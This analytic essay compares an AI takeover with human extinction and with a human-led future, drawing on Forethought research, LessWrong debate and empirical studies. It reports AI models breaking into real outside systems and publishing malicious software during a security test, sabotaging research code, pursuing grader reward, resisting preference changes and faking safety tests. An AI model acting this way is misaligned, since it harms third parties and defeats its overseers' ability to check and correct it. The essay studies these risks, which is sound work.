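Some people think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. For them, any future with enough torture in it is worse than an empty universe, whoever is in charge. Instead of r, they need to know which future would contain less torture, and Tomasik's near-tie is about as much guidance as anyone can offer on that. For a classical utilitarian, r is negative only if an AI creates more suffering than happiness in total. This could happen if its workers feel mainly pain, but the argument that they would depends on several guesses about how pain works and what an AI would need.

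### Who would use the universe if we didn't

Even if AI minds feel nothing, a takeover could be worse than extinction, because another civilisation might settle the universe if we went extinct. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers a disaster that kills all humans but spares most other mammals. Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would develop intelligence, culture and technology in that time and rebuild civilisation. If no species did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos.

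If both chances are exactly 50%, the probability that both possibilities fail and the region stays empty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If these replacement civilisations would be as good as ours on average, human extinction loses only a quarter of the value it would lose if nobody could replace us. This matches MacAskill's suggestion that preventing extinction could be worth, for example, 75% less than it seems.

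The reduction would be smaller if the replacements were worse than us, and it also depends on how humanity dies. A pandemic might leave chimpanzees and rats alive, but a disaster that sterilised the planet would leave only the aliens. Delay matters too, because a new species might take a very long time to reach the stars, and some of the resources could decay or drift out of reach in the meantime.

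If a pandemic killed everyone, another species on Earth or aliens could later use the resources we left behind. An unaligned AI that spread through space would leave them much less. It would presumably stop another species from building a rival civilisation here, and it would reach many places before aliens did.

### The cost of displacing aliens

To calculate this loss, suppose that all the resources we could reach would have a total value of 1 if people used them. Assume for now that no other species on Earth would replace us, but that aliens would use a share A of those resources if we weren't here. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Philip Trammell assume for simplicity that people and aliens evenly split the resources that each would use if the other were absent, that both use resources equally well on average, and that twice the resources produce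 twice the value.

After extinction, aliens use a share A of space and the rest stays empty. If a civilisation from Earth expands, it gets 1 − A/2 and aliens get A/2, half of what they would have had. If an unaligned AI claimed the same share as people would but did nothing of value with it, aliens would still lose half of their share, and nothing of value would replace it.

| Outcome | Value from Earth's civilisation | Value from aliens | Total | Change from extinction |
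|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | A | A | 0 |
| Human-led future | 1 − A/2 | A/2 | 1 | 1 − A |
| Valueless AI | 0 | A/2 | A/2 | −A/2 |

Dividing the AI's change by the human one gives

r = −(A/2) / (1 − A)

If A = 0.5, the AI reduces the total by 0.25, while a human-led future raises it by 0.5, so r = −0.5. The AI causes this loss without hurting anyone, by taking a quarter of the region from aliens who would have used it well.

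MacAskill and Trammell value the human-led future differently. They take f, its expected value before accounting for aliens, and subtract fA/2 for what the aliens lose. With f = 1 and A = 0.5, the human-led future is worth 0.75 instead of 0.5, and r would be −0.25/0.75 = −1/3.

Their formula subtracts the value that aliens lose to us, but f still wrongly counts people as using everything, including the A/2 that the aliens keep. People produce 1 − A/2, and subtracting the aliens' loss of A/2 from that gives 1 − A. If A = 1, aliens who are just as good as us would use the whole region without us, so our presence should add nothing. The corrected formula gives 0 in this case, while theirs gives one half. With this correction, their own assumptions give r = −0.5.

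The mistake doesn't undermine MacAskill and Trammell's main conclusion, that the possibility of aliens puts our expected future further from the best feasible one. They also acknowledge that a valueless AI that displaced good aliens would have a "very negative" effect. They then move the zero point of their scale to a takeover by such an AI, so that preventing one still counts as helping us survive rather than as improving the future. On the scale for r, extinction stays at 0 and the takeover is below it.

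The comparison gets worse for AI if another species on Earth could take our place after extinction. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one does and uses the region as well as we would, and that otherwise aliens use half of it. Extinction is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A human-led future is still worth 1, and a valueless AI that leaves aliens a quarter of the region is worth 0.25. This gives r = (0.25 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = −2. On these numbers, a pandemic that killed everyone would be much less bad than an AI takeover.

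An AI can be worse than people and still avoid a negative r. If the aliens are the only replacements and A = 0.5, r is 0 when the AI gets a third as much value from each unit of resources as people would, and 0.25 when it gets half as much. An AI that never left the solar system would displace almost nobody, so r would be close to 0 even if the AI created no value.

### How many aliens, and how good?

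The formula is very sensitive to A. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84% of Our Cosmic Resources* uses earlier models by Lukas Finnveden and Tristan Cook to estimate the share of our potential resources that other civilisations would claim if we never reached the stars. Finnveden's more cautious model gives 64%, and Cook's gives at least 84%.

These estimates differ from ordinary forecasts because they give extra weight to universes where your choice matters more. They assume a form of *evidential decision theory*, on which you should count what your exact copies elsewhere in the universe do as part of what your own choice achieves. A universe with more civilisations would tend to contain more copies of you, so it gets more weight, though it loses some if it is so crowded that you should already have seen aliens. If you count only what your own actions cause, the universes that matter most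 are those in which our descendants are alone and can reach the most. On this view, the claim that others would take most of our share is mostly wrong, and A is much lower.

The aliens' values matter too. They presumably have their own alignment problem, and some may lose control to valueless AIs. If such AIs end up with half of the resources that aliens take, and aliens use the rest as well as people would, then aliens on average create half as much value as people would with the same resources. The table gives r for a valueless AI that spreads.

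| Share aliens would use (A) | Aliens do as well as people | Half as well | A tenth as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| 64% | −0.89 | −0.31 | −0.05 |
| 84% | −2.63 | −0.57 | −0.08 |

The −2.63 is so far below zero partly because a human-led future adds so little in this case. If equally good aliens would use 84% of the resources anyway, people add only 0.16 to the total, while the AI takes away 0.42. The aliens would do nearly as much good as we would, so the most good we could do would be to avoid releasing an AI that interferes with them.

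The last column is the relevant one for someone with Yudkowsky's view of value. If human values are so fragile that nearly every unaligned AI would create a worthless future, most aliens probably wouldn't create much that we value either, so little would be lost if AI displaced them. Soares ranks aliens above AI but far below people with an aligned superintelligence. Displacement looks worst to someone who thinks that evolved minds generally create good futures and AIs generally don't.

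Aliens could also make the universe worse. *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive* raises the possibility that aliens who colonised space would do more harm than our descendants would. If aliens did as much harm with each unit of resources as humans would do good with it, an AI that kept them from half of the resources they would have used would be better than extinction. With A = 0.5, r would be 0.25, even though the AI created nothing of value.

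## What an AI that took over would value

The value of r depends on what an AI wants given that it took over. Most AIs will never seize control of the world, so this could be very different from what the average AI wants. If developers build a thousand AIs that would never disobey them and one that would, the one that would is far more likely to end up in charge.

Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note for Forethought, examines this effect by comparing an AI that seizes power with a person or small group that seizes it using AI. A human dictatorship counts as an aligned future here, because people stay in control. If a dictatorship would be worse than an AI takeover but still better than extinction, r is above 1 when dictatorship is the alternative to AI takeover. Davidson's reasoning about the AI's values is relevant even when the alternative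 is not a dictatorship.

### What training rewards

Davidson expects future AIs to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, and he thought the AIs of early 2025 were already nicer, more patient and more honest than people. Evolution rewarded selfishness and cruelty whenever our ancestors could get away with them, and people still often gain by behaving badly. Society punishes some of this, but it can't read people's thoughts or watch them all the time. AI developers, by contrast, choose what to reward and can monitor an AI's actions and even its thinking. They also train models extensively to be helpful, harmless and honest.

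He also doubts that AIs will care about things that make no sense to us, because he thinks people and AIs divide the world into much the same high-level concepts. If so, even an AI that sought power would probably have goals that people could recognise and would mostly approve of. Soares instead expects a universe full of some tiny, pointless structure.

Davidson accepts that developers may increasingly reward superhuman AIs for making their work look better than it is. He thinks training will still reward good behaviour far more reliably than evolution did, since evolution wasn't directed at good behaviour at all. He is probably right, but doing better than evolution isn't a demanding standard.

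### How a better average can produce worse rulers

We know roughly how much human values vary. Most people like happiness, love, games and friendship, though some also want terrible things. We know much less about what future AIs will value, so the range of possible AI values is wider, even if the average is better. Davidson drew human and AI values as two overlapping curves, with a line marking how bad an agent's values must be before it would seize power.

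A made-up example shows why the width matters. Suppose we score the values of people and AIs, and each group's scores follow a bell curve. People average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, while AIs average 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If only those scoring below 30 would seize power, that is about 2% of people, with an average score of 26, and 16% of AIs, with an average score of 14. AIs are 10 points better overall but 12 points worse among those who would take over, because their scores are more spread out.

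Selection could also favor people with bad traits. Davidson expects would-be dictators to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy), and he thinks people are more likely than AIs to act out of sadism or revenge. The human curve may therefore have a longer lower tail than a bell curve. But ruthless people often mistreat others to get ahead, and they would have less reason to once their power was secure.

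Seizing power may also not require exceptionally bad values. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson noted that military coups have been common when people could get away with them. If everyone scoring below 40 would seize power, that group would include about 16% of people, and their average score would be 35 instead of 26.

### Disobedience and bad aims

Davidson then corrects his own picture, arguing that whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects the law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. Even an agent with excellent goals has a reason to take over if it cares only about outcomes, because power would help it achieve those goals. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI obedient, but only moderate evidence that they failed to give it good goals.

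We can add this to the example by giving each agent a second score, for obedience, and supposing that the least obedient 2% of people and 16% of AIs seize power. The result depends on the correlation between the two scores, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always go together. The average values score of those who seize power is their group's average minus the product of the correlation, the group's standard deviation, and a factor for how rare seizing power is (2.37 for people and 1.53 for AIs). With a correlation of 0.3, the AIs that seize power average 60 − 0.3 × 30 × 1.53, or about 46.

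| Correlation between obedience and good values | People who seize power | AIs that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 43 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 33 |
| 1 | 26 | 14 |

AIs that take over score higher than people who do so when the correlation is below about 0.45. The correlation may also differ between AIs and people. Some researchers think that accepting correction is unnatural for any capable agent, which would make obedience harder to train but not good aims. If the correlation is 0.3 for AIs and 0.6 for people, AIs that take over score 46 and people who do so score 36.

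Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* gives a reason for more pessimism: if developers failed at one part of alignment, they were probably wrong about how an AI's values develop, so they should be less confident that they succeeded at the other parts.

Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. One reason is that an AI able to take over would be too competent to make disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats. He admits that a human ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well, and anyone who used AI to seize the world would presumably have such advice.

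### Objections to the comparison

Discussing Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. Hubinger would have agreed with him if developers had kept to training models on text, plus a little training on human feedback. But he expected much more reinforcement learning based on results, which he thought would make alignment harder.

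Another commenter argued that if alignment is hard, a takeover is almost no evidence about the AI's aims, because those aims were almost certain to be bad anyway. A capable AI would behave well in training whatever it wanted, since good behaviour earns reward and preserves its chances of taking over later. Rewarding kindness would then not distinguish kind AIs from the rest. This challenges Davidson more seriously than the selection effect does, because it is an objection to the claim that the average AI would have good values. If AIs averaged 20 instead of 60 in the example, they would do worse than people at every correlation.

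Others disputed the claim that AIs won't have alien goals, because neural networks often learn goals that their trainers didn't intend. One reader replied that this is mainly evidence about whether AIs will care about what we tell them to, whereas Davidson's claim was that people could describe an AI's goals using human concepts. One objector accepted this criticism, and added that researchers can usually work out what goal a simple system has learned, such as identifying rulers instead of tumours. The objector expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to recognise, but knew of no strong evidence for this. In any case, a goal that people can recognise, such as filling the universe with rulers, needn't be a good one.

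Several commenters also doubted that today's AIs are nice. They argued that a model plays a friendly character because developers trained and instructed it to, and that the same network can play very different characters. Someone replied that if a model plays one role in every relevant situation, that role is its identity. This is reasonable for situations we can observe, but we can't observe how a model behaves once it has taken over the world.

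Other objections concerned the human dictator. People die, change their minds and mostly want something from other people, even if it is only fear, so a dictator's rule might eventually give way to something better. Few dictators have strong wishes about other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well even if life near the dictator was awful. But a dictator with superhuman AI might become immortal and get excellent advice on keeping power. One who wanted to live as long as possible might also strip distant galaxies for energy. The case for recovery is therefore strongest early on, before the dictator can use AI to escape ordinary human limits.

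### A drive to finish the job

Davidson doubts his own argument mainly because future AIs may get most of their training from tasks scored by a program, such as writing software or doing research. This could instil drives to make progress every minute, avoid anything the task doesn't strictly require and never run out of time. An AI that took over with these drives might spend much of the future on projects that nobody values.

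He still expects these AIs to create a lot of value, because they would also have had some training in kindness and honesty. The amount of this training might depend on the job, with more for an AI counsellor than for one that manages logistics. Even a small share of good aims could matter a lot. Greenblatt argues that people would create most of the value with a tiny fraction of their resources, so an AI could waste 99% of the universe and nearly match them if it used the rest for the same kinds of good lives.

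Such an AI might instead learn to pursue whatever its training rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this with two copies of the same OpenAI model. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader, the system that scores the model's work, rewarded one coding style while the user or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. They trained the other copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the model follows the grader, each copy should write code in the style the grader rewards in its documents.

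Højmark and colleagues repeated the test at several stages of a training run meant only to improve capability, before any safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while its preferences among other authorities changed little. They then gave the model a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. Late in training, its honesty depended far more than before on what it believed the grader rewarded.

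As a check, they tested both a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat and the unmodified original. If the method works, the difference between the two copies should be larger for the cheating model. It was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. These results support Davidson's worry that training on automated tasks changes what AIs pursue. They don't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect another goal. In the first case, an AI might use its power mainly to secure its own reward. In the second, its goal could be almost anything.

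### The preferences of language models

Researchers still disagree about whether AIs have values at all, as *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) notes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) looked for values by asking 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time. The outcomes came from a list of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, then checked whether a single ranking could explain a model's choices.

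Larger models had more consistent preferences, and the largest contradicted themselves (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) less than 1% of the time. When they answered open questions, they gave the option they ranked highest in over 60% of cases. More capable models also had more similar rankings, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text. If that trend continues, it would matter less which company's AI took over, but any flaw the models shared would be present whichever one did.

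Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model might deny valuing one country's people more than another's if asked directly.

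Larger models generally chose against outcomes that gave AIs coercive power, which is reassuring, although some capable ones did not. They were also more likely than smaller models to choose against having their preferences changed. This is mild evidence for Davidson's distinction, since a model can become more resistant to correction without becoming more inclined to use force. But the models were only choosing between two sentences, with no consequences for them, so their choices are weak evidence of what an AI would do if it controlled a galaxy.

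Studies of games have the same weakness, because the models had no use for the money they were playing for. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* collected several such studies of older models. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people, in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other. In another, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents came to betray one another.

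### When bad training spreads

Davidson's correction depends on whether an AI's failings tend to occur together. Experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour on unrelated ones, offer some evidence that they do. After Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, the model produced text suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and calling for the eradication of humanity.

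In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured how far the effect extends. They trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets, such as bad financial advice, and used 3,202 test items to compare the models' behaviour before and after training. The items covered eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and hostility to humans, and excluded the subject each model had been trained on. For nearly every dataset, they also trained a version on the same prompts with good answers, which caused almost no misbehaviour.

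On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the models averaged between 0.001 and 0.565. A model's size didn't predict its score. Part of the highest score may reflect lost ability, because that model also did worse on ordinary tests. The lowest score may be due to the model's unusual design, which left much of its network untouched by the training. Models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in different ways. Deception was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets.

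Failings therefore often spread, but not always, and one failing doesn't bring all the others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the damage was broad but uneven, and they could partly predict it from a model's internal activity before the narrow training. This suggests a correlation above 0 but well below 1 in the earlier table. The evidence is indirect, because most of these experiments taught models to give bad answers, and none taught a model with good aims to disobey.

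A model can also behave well only in certain settings. The Decoder reported on an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat during training also tried to sabotage the research code it was helping to write. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but not when programming. People who judge a model's values by talking to it could easily miss such behaviour.

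### Models that broke into real systems

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' computers during security tests. The models had to find a secret on a fictional company's system. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it to them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

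Anthropic first reported in July that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. Its alignment assessment in September largely rejected this as an excuse. Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, but when Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, they judged 79% of the evidence to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

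Anthropic then reran the model from key moments with altered inputs. At one point, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. A plain statement that it had reached the public internet did stop it from uploading the software by its original route. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next step, but only 40% when given three steps earlier.

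The other models' behavior was less alarming. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It stopped in reruns where permission was clearly denied. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end the task eight times, but the command didn't work.

All this looks much more like a drive to finish the task than like hostility or ambition. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no attempt to hide anything and no coordination between AIs. It suspects that cheating in training contributed to the behavior. In a simulation of a similar attack, a Claude model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, while its ordinary models never did. But finding no further goals is weak evidence that a model has none, because an exercise with one narrow objective gives it little opportunity to show any.

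In 150 simulated security exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Newer models did better, but Claude Opus 5 still did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates probably overstate how often the models would do such things in ordinary use, because the tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also correctly believed that the environments were simulated.

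Not every failure looks like single-minded work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers in test scenarios. Many people would admire a human employee who coached whistleblowers, so a model can depart from what its developers want without having bad aims.

### From today's models to superhuman ones

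None of these models had a realistic chance to take over the world, so nobody has observed the AIs that matter for r in an experiment. A superhuman AI would also have options that no current model has. One commenter on Davidson's note imagined an AI that still tried to be nice but had concluded that people would be happiest on drugs in a secure place, or better off not existing. Davidson acknowledges that learning more about the world can change values, as it has for people over the past thousand years, but notes that this would also happen if humans stayed in control.

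Tests will also reveal less as AIs become better at recognising them. Anthropic's pre-release checks didn't predict the 2026 incidents, even though the models didn't try to hide what they did. An AI that wanted to hide its aims would be much harder to assess.

Suppose an AI is equally likely to have good or bad aims, and one with good aims passes a set of safety tests 95% of the time. If an AI with bad aims can't fake good behaviour and passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance of good aims from 50% to 83%. If it can fake well enough to pass 90% of the time, a pass raises that chance to only 51%.

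These figures are lower for an AI that takes over, because AIs with bad aims are more likely to do so. If they are ten times as likely as AIs with good aims to seize power, an AI that passed the tests and later took over has a 32% chance of good aims if bad AIs can't fake the tests, and about a 10% chance if they can. If Davidson is right that bad aims make a takeover only slightly more likely, say twice as likely, those chances rise to 70% and 35%. Developers can estimate how often a deliberately corrupted model passes their tests, but they can't measure how much bad aims raise the chance of a takeover without letting AIs take over.

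## How good a future under human control would be

r can be high simply because people would do badly with the future. Suppose an unaligned AI would achieve 1% of the value of the best feasible future. The table shows r for three guesses about what people would achieve if they stayed in control.

| Value of the human future | r | Value lost if AI takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the best feasible | 0.01 | 89 points |
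| 10% | 0.10 | 9 points |
| 2% | 0.50 | 1 point |

The AI does the same thing in every row, so someone who moves from the first row to the last raises their r 45-fold without learning anything about AI.

The first row fits the view that a rich, free and peaceful world would be close to ideal. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill take a view nearer the second. Their paper *No Easy Eutopia* argues that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value. Its sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), considers whether people would reach that narrow range anyway.

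### Why a wonderful world might fall far short

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any one time are wonderfully happy and free to live as they like, on a restored Earth where animals suffer very little. Their summary post, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, compares having this utopia for certain with a gamble with a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. They disagree with the strong intuition that the certain utopia is better, which would imply that it is worth more than 10% of the best case.

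They argue that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished people cruelly, and that often even the victims didn't see that this was wrong. Today, the suffering on factory farms may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over recent centuries. People who don't care about animals usually see some other great wrong in the present. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, and people who think that everyone matters equally point to the millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases. These views conflict, but nearly all of them imply that a prosperous society can go badly wrong without most of its members noticing.

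Greater wealth would solve some of these problems, but it would also bring choices with no safe option:

- **Population.** If total well-being is what matters, the best future may contain enormous numbers of beings with fairly modest lives. If only well-being above some threshold counts, that same future could be worthless.
- **Digital minds.** If people own them like software, they may live much worse than they could have. If they get the vote, they may soon outnumber people and run everything, which would be a disaster on views that give human values special importance.
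- **Well-being.** A universe of minds in permanent bliss is close to perfect for a hedonist. It is nearly worthless to someone who thinks a good life needs knowledge, friendship and achievement.
- **Space.** Letting people claim whatever they reach first could give most galaxies to the few who are keenest to grab them. Equal shares could give most of them to people who waste them.

A society could also ban the best things in life because they seemed unnatural, or use up its resources too quickly. People living with any of these mistakes might be content.

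### Multiplying the mistakes

How much a mistake reduces the value of the future depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose value depends on five things, such as how many lives there are, how happy, free and varied they are, and how well people treat digital minds, and that society scores 60% on each. If value is the average of the scores, the future achieves 60% of the possible value. If value is their product, it achieves 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

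Raising one of the five scores to 100% would increase this only to 13%, while raising all five to 90% would increase it to 59%. A society that scored 100% on four and 5% on the fifth would achieve only 5% overall, although its average score would be 81%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a version in which each of the five scores is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then has a value of about 0.03, roughly a fifteenth of the 0.48 or so that the best one in a thousand reaches. They compare this to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression. That person's well-being may be closer to the typical person's than to that of someone with no such problem.

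The model assumes that the five scores should be multiplied, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of the content feed did. It also assumes that the scores are independent, which is harder to believe, because a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population too. In the extreme case, a single cause might determine all five scores, with a 60% chance that all are perfect and a 40% chance that all are zero. Each score would still average 60%, but the expected value would be 60% instead of 8%.

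Even if only a small share of possible futures are good, that doesn't by itself make a good future unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but aeroplanes are common because engineers try to build them. The chance of a good future depends on whether people would agree on what one is and try to create it.

### Would people come to agree?

Will MacAskill was surprised by how many people expect moral views to converge so strongly that even a world under one ruler would have a good chance of a near-best future. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* thought that if basically well-intentioned people controlled an aligned AI, they would hold what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a Long Reflection, a period of careful thought before humanity does anything irreversible. On this view, moral questions don't need to be answered now because people would answer them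 during that period. Greenblatt also expects thoughtful people to converge substantially, towards roughly utilitarian views like his own.

There is some reason to think a future under human control would be good. People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disputes are about facts that a superintelligent adviser could settle. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and women have improved over the last few centuries. Wealth may also help, because once people have everything they want for themselves, even a weak wish to do good could determine how they spend most of their money.

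*Convergence and Compromise* replies to each of these points. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them is weak evidence of what people ultimately want. A hedonist and someone who values satisfying preferences can both support a new hospital, but they would redesign the human mind in very different ways. Two people who start at the same spot must still be close together after walking 10 metres each, but they may be far apart after walking 100 miles.

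Past progress also relied heavily on mistreated groups campaigning for themselves. Chickens can't do this, nor can people who will never exist, and developers could design digital minds to enjoy servitude.

Good advice helps only people who want to follow it. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after a million years of moral reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead, but they would probably still buy the present. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. People may use AI advisers in the same way.

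The advice may also be bad. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one commenter warned that AI could stay much worse at philosophy than at mathematics or science, because training works best where answers are quick and easy to check. Such an AI might become good at defending bad moral arguments before it became good at finding correct ones. Another participant replied that AI systems had been pretty good at philosophy so far, and that philosophy doesn't have to wait for slow experiments. Either way, a society that relied on AI for its moral thinking would find it hard to tell whether its AI was finding correct arguments or just defending bad ones well.

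Great wealth doesn't seem to make people very generous either. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would earn them about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This figure excludes money promised but not yet given, so it may understate their generosity. But even in a much richer future, selfish wants need not run out. Someone might want a thousand more years of bliss, a thousand copies of themselves, or more galaxies than a rival has.

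Moorhouse and MacAskill argue more generally that convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are such truths, the correct view will probably seem alien to most people, who may avoid learning it or learn it and not care. If there aren't, a good future is one you would endorse after reflection, and other people may endorse a different one after theirs. Even two classical utilitarians would converge only if they agreed on which physical systems have feelings and which of all possible experiences is best.

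The second half of this argument depends on how narrow the target is. If you would value another utilitarian's favourite experience half as much as your own, you would lose half the value to the disagreement, but if you would value it a hundredth as much, as Greenblatt suggested might happen between people and AIs, you would lose nearly all of it. Nobody knows how large such gaps would be between people who had reflected for a very long time.

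### Buying the distant galaxies

People who disagree about what makes a future good can still benefit from trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the small group takes the other 20 billion or so galaxies within reach, both get nearly everything they want. MacAskill thinks some agreement about values, combined with this kind of trade, is the most likely way to get close to the best feasible future.

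Greenblatt suggests that people who mostly compete for status would sell distant computing power cheaply, which would let a minority afford this. In his example, people who want to do good on a huge scale hold 10% of all resources, and the status-seekers hold the other 90%.

Suppose there are 100 units of distant computing power and altruists start with 10. They trade their land on Earth, which status-seekers prize, for 80 more. If only the altruists' use of computing power has any value, the trade raises the value of the future from 10% of what was possible to 90%. If galaxies or computers become the status symbols instead, the value may stay near 10%. Greenblatt doubts that computing power would become a leading status symbol, but accepts that it might. The difference between the first and second rows of the opening table could therefore depend on what very rich people treat as status symbols.

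Trade is much less useful when everyone wants as many galaxies as possible. Worshippers of two rival gods, for example, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Two such groups with different ideas of happiness would gain from trade only if they found a use of resources that nearly satisfied both, such as a society that is both very blissful and very wise, and there may be no such use.

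In that case, a lot depends on how much the altruists start out owning. *Convergence and Compromise* offers a rough guess that altruists of the right kind will be about ten times as common among people whose wants never run out as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 is such an altruist, they would make up about 1% of that group, and without useful trades they might secure only about 1% of the value.

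### Goods that everyone wants a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes another kind of trade that could work even then. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with either simulated copies of themselves or flourishing civilisations. Each person gives a galaxy of their own copies 1,000 points, a galaxy of anyone else's copies 0 points, and a galaxy of flourishing civilisations 1 point, whoever owns it.

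Acting alone, everyone chooses copies and gets 1,000 points. If they all agree to build flourishing civilisations instead, each gets a million points. By their own standards, they are all a thousand times better off, and almost none of them had to be altruistic. The deal only works with more than 1,000 people. If there were only 500, each person would get 500 points and prefer the copies. This is one reason to spread power widely, since a single ruler would have nobody to make the deal with.

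Each person would do best by keeping their copies while everyone else built civilisations. A contract that takes effect only when all million people sign fails if one refuses. If it needs only 90% of them, many will hope to be among the other 10%. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute to it. Forethought therefore tentatively prefers governments that can tax people and spend the money on goods they vote for.

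People may not behave as the example assumes. When they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others, they very rarely decide to give a larger share of their income. They might likewise spend a fixed share, say 5%, on shared goods even if those goods became a million times cheaper. They could also agree on something bad, such as excessive punishment, or on leaving most of space as an empty nature reserve. The argument shows that selfishness alone need not ruin a human future, provided people can set up institutions that work on this scale.

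### What threats could take back

The more precisely groups know each other's values, the easier it is for them to trade and to threaten each other. The threats between AIs described earlier could also occur between groups of people with aligned AIs. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

Threats could do great damage even if only a few were carried out. Suppose 99% of resources produce 1 point of good per unit, and the other 1% is used to carry out threats. If each unit used for threats produces 50 points of suffering, the total for 100 units falls from 100 to 49. At 100 points of suffering per unit, the total is −1, and the future is slightly worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked into threats in much depth, and they are not sure that rival groups would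 all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was below 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further work lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. If an AI future is worth 1%, r is between 0.1 and 0.2. The estimate is a personal judgment, and he says it sets aside the risk of astronomical suffering.

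In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik gives about a 70% chance that if humans or their descendants settle space, they will cause more suffering than they prevent. The estimate leaves out happiness, so it doesn't mean he expects the future to be bad on balance by other people's standards.

A future could achieve only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value and still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far, as Moorhouse pointed out in the discussion thread.

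### Loyal AI and good aims

Solving alignment does not fix any of these problems. An AI that faithfully does what its user wants will help a factory farmer raise more chickens in less space, help a majority enforce a ban on whatever a minority values most, and help someone who wants to own galaxies acquire more of them. Developers can train it to obey the law and refuse to assist with obvious crimes, but most of the mistakes on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list would be legal, and many would be popular.

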